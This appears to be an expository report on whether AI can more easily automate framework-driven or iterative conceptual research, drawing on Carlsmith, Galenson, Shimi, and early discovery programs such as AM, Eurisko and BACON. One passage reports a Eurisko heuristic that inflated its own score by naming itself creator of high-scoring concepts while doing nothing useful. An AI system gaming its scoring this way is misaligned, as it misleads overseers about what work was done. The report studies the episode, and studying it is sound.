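# Which styles of conceptual research AI assistants can most easily automate

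## Two styles of conceptual research

Conceptual research is research that people have to judge mainly by thinking and arguing about it, because neither an experiment nor a formal proof can settle it at the time it has to be judged. It includes much of philosophy, forecasts about the distant future, and parts of AI safety theory. Some researchers fix a framework of definitions and assumptions at the start and work out what follows from it. Others start from a vague intuition, make an attempt, find fault with it and try again, and often end up with a different question from the one they began with.

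AI systems have begun to take over parts of research, and they may be able to automate one of these two styles more easily than the other. Any difference matters a good deal for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as intended, because some of its researchers hope to pass much of their own work to AI. Writers use "conceptual", "iteration" and "automate" to mean quite different things, so comparing the two styles requires defining these terms first.

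### Research that only argument can judge

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people evaluate it. In some domains, they mainly judge work by whether it improves a number, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. In what he called normal science, the questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was useful or whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data. But evaluators can still rely on experiments, or on the methods mathematicians and logicians use to check arguments. Conceptual research is research where neither experiments nor those methods help evaluators much.

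This definition doesn't depend on how hard or original the thinking was. Carlsmith calls Einstein's theory of relativity a giant conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside his definition because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A forecast about the year 2050 has a factual answer, but it counts as conceptual research today because nobody has access to that answer yet. Work can also stop being conceptual research when it becomes testable. Some worries about AI systems that deceive their trainers began as pure theory, and researchers can now test parts of them on more capable models.

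On the web forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* thought that this undersold the role of concepts in ordinary science. The commenter had found two very different figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, around 1 millisecond and around 10. The likely explanation was that one research team had not measured what it thought it had. Repeating both experiments would not reveal this, so somebody has to think of it. Carlsmith replied that the example shows a need for conceptual thinking, which he agreed is everywhere in normal science. But the work is not conceptual research in his sense, because a laboratory can plausibly test the idea once someone has had it.

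*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) makes almost the same distinction. It defines conceptual questions as those with no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution, but on which people can make progress by debating arguments. Questions about free will and ethics are conceptual in this sense, while the Riemann conjecture, a mathematical statement related to prime numbers, is not.

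Many fields mix the two. In voting theory, a proof can show whether a list of axioms contradicts itself, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question. Similarly, in any formal framework, competent readers can check the theorems, but only argument can show whether the definitions capture what their author had in mind. Someone who works within a fixed mathematical framework therefore spends much of their time on the checkable part, and a comparison of styles can easily become a comparison of mathematics with philosophy.

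### Galenson's two kinds of innovator

The division into styles grew out of a study of painters. In *The Two Life Cycles of Human Creativity*, the economist David Galenson (2003) asked at what stage of life great innovators are most creative, and found that the answer differed between two types. Experimental innovators have imprecise goals. They paint the same subject many times, change its treatment by trial and error, and rarely feel that they have succeeded. Conceptual innovators can state a work's purpose in advance, and often plan it in detail before carrying it out. Pablo Picasso, Galenson's model of the conceptual type, made more than 400 studies for *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*. Paul Cézanne, his model of the experimental type, wrote to a friend a month before his death that he seemed to be making slow progress.

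Galenson ran regressions on all auction sales of paintings by Cézanne and Picasso from 1970 to 1997. The value of Cézanne's paintings increases with his age when he made them, up to his death at 67, whereas Picasso's most valuable work dates from 1907, when he was 26. Galenson then counted the illustrations in 33 English-language textbooks, and each painter's most illustrated year was also the year of his most valuable work. By 2003 he had studied more than 125 modern painters, and he reported that nearly all fitted the pattern. His explanation was that trial and error takes decades, while a radical break with convention comes more easily to someone who has not yet formed habits of thought.

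A scholar who decides which painters were "experimental" by studying their methods may be influenced by knowing how their careers went. Weinberg and Galenson (2019), in *Creative Careers*, addressed this problem by counting features of the texts they classified. They took the most cited publications of 31 Nobel laureates in economics, examined up to 19 pages of each, and built an index. Assumptions and proofs, equations and a mathematical appendix moved a work towards the conceptual end, while references to specific places, periods, industries or commodities moved it towards the experimental end. The laureates fell along a continuum, with Harry Markowitz at one extreme and Douglass North at the other. Weinberg and Galenson estimate that the chance of publishing one's single best work peaks at about age 25 for the most conceptual laureate and in the mid-50s for the most experimental. The sample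 is small and includes only Nobel laureates.

The evidence is thinner for the natural sciences. Galenson (2010), in *Late Bloomers in the Arts and Sciences*, wrote that nobody had yet studied the two types systematically in these fields. Galenson and Pope (2013), in *Experimental and Conceptual Innovators in the Sciences*, then examined Charles Darwin as an experimental innovator and Albert Einstein as a conceptual one.

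So Einstein is a great conceptual innovator for Galenson, but relativity is not conceptual research for Carlsmith. They don't disagree about Einstein, because Galenson uses "conceptual" to describe how a person works, in this case by deduction from a clear idea, while Carlsmith uses it to describe how other people can judge the results. Conversely, a philosopher who keeps returning to one problem for thirty years does conceptual research by Carlsmith's definition but is an experimental innovator by Galenson's. In discussing what AI can take over, this report uses "conceptual research" in Carlsmith's sense, and Galenson's "conceptual" describes only one of the ways to do it.

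### Mosaics and palimpsests

In *Mosaic and Palimpsests*, an essay for the AI alignment company Conjecture, Adam Shimi (2022) tried to apply Galenson's categories to conceptual alignment research and found them unwieldy. They were too specific to painting, since a contrast between ideas and visual sensations means little for a mathematician. Galenson also relied on traces of planning, such as preparatory drawings and outlines, but people looking at a research result can't see the process behind it, and nearly every researcher does some preparatory work anyway. Finally, Galenson sorted people, and Shimi could not place even himself, because he thought abstractly but also iterated all the time.

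The study of economists, which Shimi did not discuss, answers part of this. Weinberg and Galenson scored published texts, so they did not need drafts. Their markers would not help much in alignment, however, because conceptual work of either style seldom mentions a commodity and may or may not contain equations. Their data do support Galenson's view that style belongs to the person. Stable differences between individuals account for about 72% of the variance in the index and age for about 1%, so prize-winning economists seem to have a style and keep it. It is hard to guess whether the same is true of researchers in a young field like alignment.

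Shimi applied the contrast between confident structure and hesitant iteration to creators' works rather than to the creators themselves. A mosaic is a set of research works that all fit within a simple, explicit structure that existed beforehand, with new work building on earlier work. The structure can be as small as some assumptions about one subproblem or as large as a whole paradigm. A palimpsest, named after medieval manuscripts that monks wrote over, is a set of works that iterate without a clear initial vision. Each attempt refines, corrects or replaces an earlier one in pursuit of the intuition that prompted the work. Framework-driven elaboration adds to a mosaic, and iterative exploration produces a palimpsest.

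Shimi's mosaics include *Finite Factored Sets*, a mathematical framework by the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant. It starts from a small definition. A finite factored set is a finite set of possible outcomes together with a collection of ways to divide it into parts, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always singles out exactly one outcome. Two coin tosses have four possible outcomes, and the factors are "how the first coin fell" and "how the second coin fell". The history of a question about the outcome is the smallest set of factors that settles the answer. The question of how the first coin fell has only the first factor in its history, while the question of whether the two coins match has both.

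Garrabrant counts one question as earlier than another if its history is a strictly smaller part of the other's, so the first coin comes before the match. This defines a notion of time using only set theory. Garrabrant calls two questions independent if their histories share no factor. Later work takes these definitions as given. A researcher can prove further theorems about independence or apply the definitions to problems of cause and effect, and each result adds to the framework without changing the others.

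Paul Christiano's writing on amplification is in the opposite style. The basic idea is that a person who can delegate subquestions to many copies of an AI assistant should be able to answer harder questions than the person or the assistant could alone. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate this whole system, and repeat the process. Christiano returned to this and related ideas in many blog posts, each time taking a slightly different angle or fixing a fault in the previous version. Shimi thinks this is a core reason Christiano is hard to read. Most of the posts don't give a complete, current account of the approach, and the details make sense only to someone who has understood the earlier posts.

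Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research covers both styles. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include a 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues on amplification and a 2021 attempt by Garrabrant and colleagues to formalize agency.

Some work falls between the two styles. Shimi's example is infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with a collaborator who writes as Diffractor. In this theory, an agent reasons with sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, so that it can act sensibly in a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe in full. Most of the results fit cleanly within a fixed formalism, as in a mosaic, but the formalism's purpose stays vague. As Shimi understood the process, many results were unplanned, and the researchers might change their aims in response.

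Shimi assigned these labels from his own reading, without a scoring rule like the one for the economists, and he offered the scheme as a first approximation. He also suggested that a mosaic may require a palimpsest before it, which bears directly on automation. A reader of *Finite Factored Sets* cannot see how many other definitions Garrabrant may have discarded before reaching the finished framework. If an AI system then proves the next ten theorems, it has taken over the work of extending the mosaic, but the design still came from a person.

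Shimi's initial thoughts were that mosaics oversimplify and need somebody to point out the complexity they leave out, while palimpsests get lost in details and tangents and need somebody to steer them back towards concrete applications. This fits what he noticed about criticism. Readers of a mosaic tend to absorb its assumptions until they no longer see them, understand it too little to comment in detail, or reject the assumptions outright. Useful objections are therefore rare, and an AI system that produced mosaics quickly would presumably not make such objections more common. Readers of palimpsests judge them as failed mosaics and complain that the structure is missing.

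### Three activities behind the word "iteration"

Almost all research involves trying again, so it doesn't help much to know that a style is iterative. A mathematician inside a fixed framework may fail at a proof nine times before the tenth attempt works. An engineer may test a thousand settings of a program and keep the fastest. A theorist may decide that the last three papers asked the wrong question. What separates these cases is how much the researcher is free to change after a failure. The theory of voting has room for all of them:

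| Activity | What stays the same | What changes between attempts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework-driven elaboration | Definitions, assumptions, standard of proof | The line of argument | Working out whether a given list of axioms contradicts itself |
| Search against a fixed measure | The question and the score | The candidate | Trying thousands of voting rules in simulated elections and keeping the one that rewards tactical voting least |
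| Iterative exploration | At most the starting intuition | The question, the concepts, the idea of success | Deciding that the axioms miss what people mean by fairness, and looking for others |

Search against a fixed measure probably causes the most confusion, because it is iterative and AI systems are very good at it. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) quotes a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The report describes agents, meaning AI models that act through many steps on their own, as "exceptionally strong" on problems where progress is easy to verify and many approaches take little effort to try. This is weak evidence that they can do the iterative style of conceptual research, because Christiano's revisions changed the formulation of the problem itself, whereas the engineer with a thousand settings can rely on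 the stopwatch throughout.

A project can also shift from one activity to another without anyone saying so. Suppose the winning rule in the simulated elections turns out to be absurd, and the team rewrites the score. The team has stopped searching and started revising its framework. To judge how much of that shift was automated, we need to know whether the program or the people noticed the problem.

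### What "easier to automate" can mean

In the weakest sense, automating research means AI takes over more of the steps, such as drafting, calculating, searching the literature and proving lemmas. In a stricter sense, it means each good result takes less human time. In the strictest sense, it means the work needs no human.

Automating most of the steps in a research project can save little time, or even slow the work down. Suppose a researcher needs ten days to produce one good result alone. She then gets an AI system that does all the drafting. She spends *s* days setting up each attempt and *c* days checking the output, and a share *p* of the attempts are good. Her time per good result is (*s* + *c*) / *p*. With half a day of setup, one day of checking and one good attempt in five, that is 7.5 days, a modest gain. If only one attempt in twenty is good, it is 30 days, and she would be faster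 working alone, even though the AI system does nearly every step.

This calculation is easier for a mosaic than for a palimpsest. A theorem either holds or doesn't (though one that holds may be dull), so *p* has a fairly clear meaning. In iterative exploration, the failed attempt may be the useful one. Shimi wrote that the interesting part of his own abandoned projects was the inadequacy they revealed. How efficient the style seems therefore depends on whether such attempts are counted as waste or as progress.

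The meanings can also diverge in forecasts. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), David Africa wrote that AI was rapidly automating technical execution but could not yet replace human judgement about whether a formalization captures the right concern. He thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. If he is right, machines will take over more and more steps, but a person will still be needed. He even expects senior researchers with good taste to become more valuable as execution gets easier.

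Carlsmith calls the strictest sense of automation "hand-off", where humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. His own target is lower: AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts, possibly still under human supervision. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that a process which still requires humans is "not really 'automation'", and that it would prevent anyone from quickly turning large amounts of computing power into large amounts of research. Carlsmith answered that humans need not delay the process, since they could review the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. That works if review is quick compared with the research, so it depends heavily on *c*.

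One of Shimi's open problems from 2022, "Accelerating Palimpsests", is how human experimental innovators could get stronger faster. They tend to peak late, and those who expect powerful AI soon do not have decades to become old masters. Shimi did not say which style would be easier to automate, and his definitions don't settle it. People had been trying to automate the invention of concepts long before his essay, with programs such as AM, which proposed mathematical concepts of its own in the 1970s.

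## Early discovery programs

Douglas Lenat wrote AM as a doctoral student at Stanford University. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) presents the program as a model of one part of mathematical research: deciding which concepts are worth defining and guessing what might be true of them. Lenat gave the program some elementary ideas about sets, but no theorem to prove or goal to reach. In about an hour of processor time, it reached prime numbers and some famous conjectures about them.

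None of the programs in this section did conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, since mathematicians can prove or refute what AM proposed, but they are the earliest good evidence on the two styles. It is unclear whether AM was an automated explorer, although a program that invents concepts and picks its own questions looks like one. More than ten years later, researchers were still arguing about why it worked.

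### How AM chose what to do

AM started with 115 concepts, such as set, list, equality, union and the composition of two operations. It stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots for definitions, examples, generalizations and other information, including a "worth" score of up to 1000. Most slots were blank at first. The program worked only by picking one slot of one concept at a time and trying to fill it in or checking the entries already there. Sometimes this produced a new concept with blank slots of its own.

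Lenat wrote about 250 heuristics to guide this process. One had AM try a more general version of any concept with very few examples. When some but not most examples of one concept were also examples of another, a second heuristic had AM create a new concept for the overlap. A third had AM look at the inputs for which an interesting function gave extreme outputs.

The heuristics also proposed new tasks, which AM kept on a ranked list called the agenda. Each task came with reasons, and each reason had a numerical rating. To rank a task, AM squared the ratings, added them up and took the square root. It then multiplied the result by a weighted average of the worth scores for the task's concept (50%), slot (30%) and type of action (20%).

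In Lenat's example, the task "fill in examples of sets" has three reasons, rated 100, 100 and 200. Their combined rating is the square root of 10,000 + 10,000 + 40,000, or about 245, so the two weaker reasons add only 45 to the strongest one's 200. Four reasons rated 50 each would combine to just 100, so a task with many weak reasons could not easily outrank a task with one good reason.

AM took the top-ranked task, allotted it time and memory according to its priority, ran the relevant heuristics and moved on to the next. Lenat tested how much this ranking mattered. When AM picked at random from the top 20 tasks, it needed about three times as much computing time for each major discovery. In a harsher test, he set all the starting worth scores to the same value and let AM pick at random from every task that any heuristic had ever proposed. That made it at least a hundred times slower.

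### The route to prime numbers

Lenat printed the list of 256 tasks from a single run, which he described as better than average. With the detours left out, the route from sets to primes goes like this:

1. AM looked for examples of equality by testing pairs of structures, and hardly any pair turned out to be equal. The heuristic about rare examples therefore sent it looking for weaker versions of equality. One of these was "same size".
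2. A heuristic called Canonize took the two relations, equality and same size, and built a function that converts one into the other by replacing every element with the symbol T. The collections (A B C) and (X Y Z) both become (T T T). The user renamed these collections of Ts "numbers".
3. AM restricted its existing operations to numbers. Joining two collections of Ts is addition. It reached multiplication in four different ways, including repeated addition, and this coincidence gave multiplication a high score.
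4. It inverted multiplication. The inverse takes a number and returns every collection of numbers above 1 with that product. For 12, these are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3).
5. Merging the contents of such collections gave it the divisors of a number.
6. The heuristic about extreme outputs suggested looking at numbers with very few divisors. AM found no number with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one divisor, and plenty with two or three.
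7. All the numbers it had found with three divisors, such as 49, were perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM raised the worth of both concepts.

In the transcript of another run, this last step raised the score of "numbers with 2 divisors" from 100 to 600, and the user then typed the name "primes".

AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. It also produced Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its first version covered all even numbers, and AM amended it after checking the smallest cases and finding that 0 and 2 failed. AM had no concept of proof, so it could only test its conjectures by checking cases in this way.

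AM predicted that the fundamental theorem of arithmetic would be useful and that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless". Both predictions came from one simple rule, though they resemble mathematical taste. The rule was that conjectures linking a new concept to the operation it came from tend to be useful. AM had defined primes through division, so the rule favored the fundamental theorem over Goldbach's conjecture, which is about addition.

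Lenat estimated that a run of AM produced 25 clearly successful concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 that were a waste of time. Nearly all the good ones were already well known. The most interesting exception was a definition of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors and no smaller number has more than four. Lenat did not think the definition was worth exploring, but the program continued and found a regularity in how these numbers factor. He then developed a small theory about them by hand, and later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition and found the same regularity in 1915.

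### Running dry

AM's early success did not last. The journalist George Johnson (1984) reported Lenat's figures in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10% after the first 200 or so discoveries. AM began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even.

AM also missed a good deal that was within its reach. Lenat noted that it never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors. It defined exponentiation, found no obvious properties and dropped it. It also defined the set of numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way, found no pattern and moved on. When a user told it to continue, it found that every odd number in the set is a prime plus 2. By Lenat's count, AM had two moments of real insight and about twenty times as many moments of stupid misdirection.

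Lenat's explanation was that AM had developed new concepts without gaining heuristics suited to them. He had written its heuristics for sets and for very general concepts such as objects and operations. When AM later worked on number theory, it had to rely on heuristics that would apply to almost anything, and it could not write better ones. Lenat described a heuristic as mostly compiled hindsight, which makes it hard to produce one before the experience it summarizes. He tested his explanation by adding some new heuristics to AM. According to Johnson, this raised the success rate only slightly, which is rather weak support.

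### What had done the work?

In "AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology", Ritchie and Hanna (1984) wrote that researchers in artificial intelligence often build large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which leaves others with nothing stable to build on. They used AM as an example because it performed impressively but its techniques were unclear.

Lenat wrote in his thesis that AM's heuristics were often combined into large pieces of code, so nobody could easily measure what each one contributed. He also wrote that AM received no help from the user in its best run, but the task list for that run shows the user supplying algorithms for square roots, the inverse of multiplication and divisors. AM already had slow methods for all three, so the user probably made it faster rather than giving it new ideas. Still, readers have to find this help in the task list to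 judge how much AM did alone.

Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which shifted much of the credit from the heuristics to the way AM represented its concepts. Lenat had already conceded the central point in *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper about AM's successor. AM stored mathematical concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and its basic moves were small changes to those programs. Because Lisp has deep ties to mathematics, a small change to a program for a useful concept often produced another useful concept, which Lenat had not planned.

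AM's step from equality to same size shows how it worked. A Lisp list is either empty or a first element followed by the rest of the list. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the rests are equal. Without the comparison of first elements, the program only checks whether both lists end at the same time. This is "same length", the starting point for the idea of number. Removing the comparison of the rests instead gives "lists with the same first element", which AM also produced but which led to nothing useful. Such a short program has only a few parts that can be removed, and removing one of them happened to lead to arithmetic.

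If the heuristics produced the discoveries, a programmer could hope to write down the judgement of good researchers and apply it to other fields. But if the discoveries owed much to the fit between Lisp and mathematics, somebody must find an equally good notation for every new field, which may be the hardest part of the research.

In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to a mailing list, Oregon State University computer scientist Tom Dietterich (1987) counted three successive explanations from Lenat and his co-authors. They first attributed AM's power to its heuristics, then to its representation. By 1987, they said that AM and its successor were limited because they lacked the huge stock of everyday knowledge that people share. Dietterich thought that nobody had established or rigorously tested any of these explanations.

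Dietterich's own guess was that AM's operations for building concepts, such as composing two functions or inverting one, produced a space so full of interesting mathematics that almost any search would have found some. He had a little evidence for this. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had applied a set of such operations by brute force, without heuristics and without editing the internal code of the starting concepts, and had obtained addition, multiplication, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms, among others.

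Lenat's experiments with random choice don't show which view is right. Dietterich accepted that brute force would be slower and denied only that the slowdown would grow exponentially, so a hundredfold slowdown in one short run is compatible with both views.

### Eurisko rewrites its heuristics

If AM failed because it could not produce new heuristics, the natural remedy was to treat heuristics as another kind of concept and let the program experiment on them. Lenat began building such a program, Eurisko, in 1976. The work went badly at first because each heuristic in AM was a large block of Lisp code, and small changes to it almost always produced a rule that was useless or worse.

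*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives an example of why rules are so fragile. An expert system for chemical spills has three rules, for treating sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid with lime. When the lime runs out, someone replaces "lime" with "lye" in all three. The rules for acetic and hydrochloric acid still work, because the lime was needed only to neutralize the acid, but the rule for sulphuric acid fails, because its product also had to be insoluble and lye produces a soluble one. The wording of the rules doesn't show this difference, so a program that edits them needs information about the purpose of each part.

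Lenat therefore designed a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of slots, which held different kinds of conditions and actions and the heuristic's worth. Changing one slot now usually produced a rule that at least made sense. In effect, he designed the language to suit heuristics as Lisp had happened to suit AM's mathematical concepts, though he wrote that the language also partly evolved. Eurisko could then generalize, specialize, score and discard heuristics just as it did mathematical concepts. It could also alter its own control code, but Lenat reported that this had always resulted in bugs.

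Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. A fleet can have up to about 100 ships, and each design involves some 50 decisions about armour, fuel, weapons and so on. As Johnson described it, Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game, and the program ran some 10,000 simulated battles, changing its fleets after each one. The worth of energy guns, for example, fell from 500 to 100 because ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them.

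Most human players brought about 20 lightly armoured ships with big guns to the 1981 national championship. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In its first battle it lost 50 ships and destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20. It won the tournament easily. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week in advance, and Eurisko won again. Lenat said a week would not have been enough in the first year, but that by 1982 the program had learned heuristics general enough to carry over to the new rules.

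Lenat left Eurisko running overnight, read the results in the morning, encouraged the conjectures that looked most fruitful and removed mistakes. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as valuable, while he recognized the value of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. His contribution was a large part of the research and the part that called for judgement.

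One of Eurisko's heuristics shows what can go wrong when no person checks a program's results. Lenat noticed that the heuristic's worth kept rising, although all it did was look for new concepts with high scores and enter its own name as their creator. Eurisko could change its heuristics, but it still ranked them by a score, and this one scored well without doing anything useful.

### CYRANO and the broken cycle

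Ken Haase, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko and came to a more specific diagnosis. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he described discovery as a cycle in which a program examines its current concepts, forms new ones from the regularities it finds, and then examines those. Progress stops if the program cannot use its new concepts in the next round.

Haase found such a break at the most impressive point in AM's run, the step from sets to numbers. The heuristic Canonize recognized a few simple changes to lists, such as adding, removing or reordering elements. It produced collections of Ts, which have no internal structure for the same heuristic to work on, and AM used it only once. A mathematician who has learned to treat all collections of the same size as one number can repeat the trick, for instance by treating all numbers with the same remainder as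 one object. AM could not, because in AM a number was just a particular kind of collection. When he named the concept, Lenat himself supplied the idea that (T T T) stands for everything that comes in threes.

Haase's program, CYRANO, replaced the collections of Ts with actual classes, such as the class of all lists with five elements. In principle, it could sort these classes into further classes. But Haase wrote that CYRANO had not yet got far enough to show which of the many possible abstractions were worth keeping. His repair to the cycle was plausible, but he had no evidence yet that it would keep producing good concepts.

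### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON had a much narrower job. Pat Langley began it at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon and other colleagues. It took tables of measurements and looked for laws in them. Three of its heuristics are enough for Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to go round it:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row, report a law.
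- If two quantities increase together, look at their ratio.
- If one quantity increases while another decreases, look at their product.

The table below gives the distance *D* in multiples of the Earth's distance and the period *P* in years:

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
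| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance *D* and period *P* increase together, so the program tries the ratio *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. That product rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet to within rounding error. This is Kepler's third law, that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period.

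BACON found Kepler's third law in three steps, but people had prepared its data table, choosing to include distance and period and leave out brightness and colour. Astronomers of Kepler's time measured the planets' positions in the sky as angles, and had to assume a layout of the solar system to calculate distances from the Sun. Later versions of BACON could introduce a few quantities of their own, such as a fixed number for each object that made a law fit the data, but they still started from variables that a person had picked.

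### Which style did these programs automate?

BACON searched against a fixed measure. It always looked for a combination of the given columns that stays constant, and it succeeded when it found one. Eurisko's design of Traveller fleets was mostly the same kind of search. The program rewrote its heuristics along the way, but the test throughout was whether the fleets won battles, just as recent program search with language models uses a fixed score.

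AM is harder to place because it had no such test. It can be read as an explorer, since nobody told it to find primes, and Lenat wrote that it would have been acceptable if AM had stayed in set theory. It dropped topics, returned to them, amended its conjectures and pursued at least one idea that Lenat thought was a waste of time. It can also be read as elaborating a framework Lenat supplied. On this view, arithmetic was already implicit in the 115 concepts, the 250 heuristics and the operations for combining concepts, and AM derived it from them.

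Several of Lenat's experiments help to choose between the two readings. In one, he gave all the starting concepts a worth of 200. AM took about three times as long to make each major discovery, but it made the same discoveries in the same order, and many of the scores drifted back to about their usual values. So the initial scores did not determine what AM discovered, which supports the first reading. But because AM made its discoveries in the same order even after a much longer search, its path may well have been predetermined.

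In another experiment, Lenat removed the concept of equality from AM. The program never rediscovered it or reached numbers by another route, and instead derived boring results about types of lists. This suggests that AM depended heavily on the concepts it was given and was much less able than a researcher to start from different ones.

The geometry test showed that AM's heuristics were not just a coded path to the primes. Lenat added about twenty concepts, such as point, line and triangle, but no new heuristics, and AM derived congruent and similar triangles. But people had again supplied the definitions that it built on. Lenat wrote that the heuristics and starting concepts in some sense "encode" AM's discoveries. He later made a similar point about physics: a program that experiments in a simulated Newtonian world can at best rediscover Newton's mechanics, because nothing in that world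 is relativistic.

AM fits the elaboration reading better overall than iterative exploration, although it elaborated by adding definitions and conjectures, whereas a mathematician in a fixed framework would mostly prove theorems. The deciding evidence is how AM behaved when its search went badly. In one transcript, it printed a warning that no task on its agenda had a score above 200. AM could detect that all its available tasks scored low, but not that its criteria for what was interesting had stopped working, because those criteria were in its heuristics, which did not change. Iterative exploration requires revising such criteria. Eurisko is the only one of these programs that attempted this on any scale, and it did so with Lenat checking the results each morning.

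People did plenty of exploring around these programs, though, and each attempt replaced the question behind the previous one. Lenat first asked whether a few hundred heuristics could guide discovery. When AM stopped making discoveries, he asked how a program could learn new heuristics, and when that failed, what language would make heuristics easy to change. Haase responded to the same failure by asking what form a concept must have before a program can build on it.

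## The case that framework-driven work is easier to automate

AM worked out consequences of concepts that Lenat had given it. Language models now do this kind of work on a much larger scale, and they do it best when the problem is stated exactly. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are "well-defined enough to judge". A fixed framework makes tasks well defined, so AI will probably take over mosaics before palimpsests.

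Nobody seems to have argued outright that framework-driven work is easier to automate in conceptual research generally, so the case draws on results from logic and mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao comes closest to stating it. According to a magazine profile quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Tao expects a shift to "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines split complex problems into pieces, with people doing the creative pieces and AI most of the technical work.

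### What a fixed framework gives a machine

A framework defines which steps are valid. For anyone who accepts Garrabrant's definition of a history, the definitions determine whether the histories of two questions share a factor. Someone working on the intuition behind amplification can answer an objection by changing the proposal, the goal or the assumptions, and it is hard to say in advance which of these changes would be progress.

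Framework-driven work is also easier to divide into separate tasks. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open mathematical problems, and its organisers have stated 1,939 of them in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. A volunteer's AI agent picks a problem, works on it using the volunteer's computer and submits a proof, which the software then accepts or rejects. The agents can work almost independently of each other. This approach would be poorly suited to continuing Christiano's blog posts, because each attempt in them depends on what was wrong with the last one.

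A framework is also short enough to give an AI in full. The definitions of finite factored sets fit easily in a prompt, while Christiano's ideas are spread over many posts. This advantage has probably shrunk, since current models can read all the posts, though they still can't read the failed attempts that a researcher never wrote down.

Formal checking matters most because it saves people from reading failed attempts. If one attempt in ten is good and each takes a day to check, a person spends ten days reading for every good result. A proof checker that rejects the nine failures cuts this to one day, or less if the person relies on it to verify the proof and reads only the statement of the theorem.

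### Gödel's ontological argument

Most examples of formal checking come from mathematics, which Carlsmith's definition excludes, but a small field called computational metaphysics applies the same tools to philosophy. Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo describe its aim as rigorously formalising philosophical arguments and assessing their logic on a computer. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) recounts an early success. Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta had reconstructed Anselm's medieval argument for the existence of God using three premises, and with the help of a theorem prover they discovered that one of them was enough.

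The best-known case concerns a later argument by the logician Kurt Gödel, who left two handwritten pages intended to prove that a God-like being necessarily exists. Gödel took the idea of a "positive" property as basic, without defining it. His main assumptions and definitions, slightly simplified, are:

- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the other one is positive too.
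- A being is God-like if it has every positive property, and being God-like is itself positive.
- An essence of a thing is a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has.
- A thing has necessary existence if each of its essences must have an instance, and necessary existence is positive.

The first two assumptions imply that every positive property could have an instance. A property that nothing could have would imply every property, because there could be no counterexample. If it were positive, some property and its negation would then both be positive, which the first assumption forbids. So a God-like being is possible. With some further steps, including the assumption that positive properties are necessarily positive, Gödel concluded that such a being necessarily exists.

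The computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller and the logician Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo formalized Gödel's argument so that a computer could check it in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013). Existing theorem provers could reason about properties as well as objects, but they did not support "necessarily" or "possibly". The two researchers therefore translated each statement into a function that returns true or false for each possible world, so that "necessarily *A*" became "*A* is true in every world accessible from this one". Ordinary provers then confirmed the steps of a version of the argument by the logician Dana Scott.

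Gödel's own version did much worse. It differs from Scott's in the definition of an essence. Scott required a thing to actually have the property that is its essence, and Gödel's manuscript leaves this out. The omission is fatal:

1. Nothing can be different from itself, so the property of being different from itself implies every property.
2. By Gödel's definition, this impossible property is therefore an essence of everything.
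3. Necessary existence is positive, so something could have it.
4. If something did, each of its essences would need an instance, including the impossible one. This is a contradiction.

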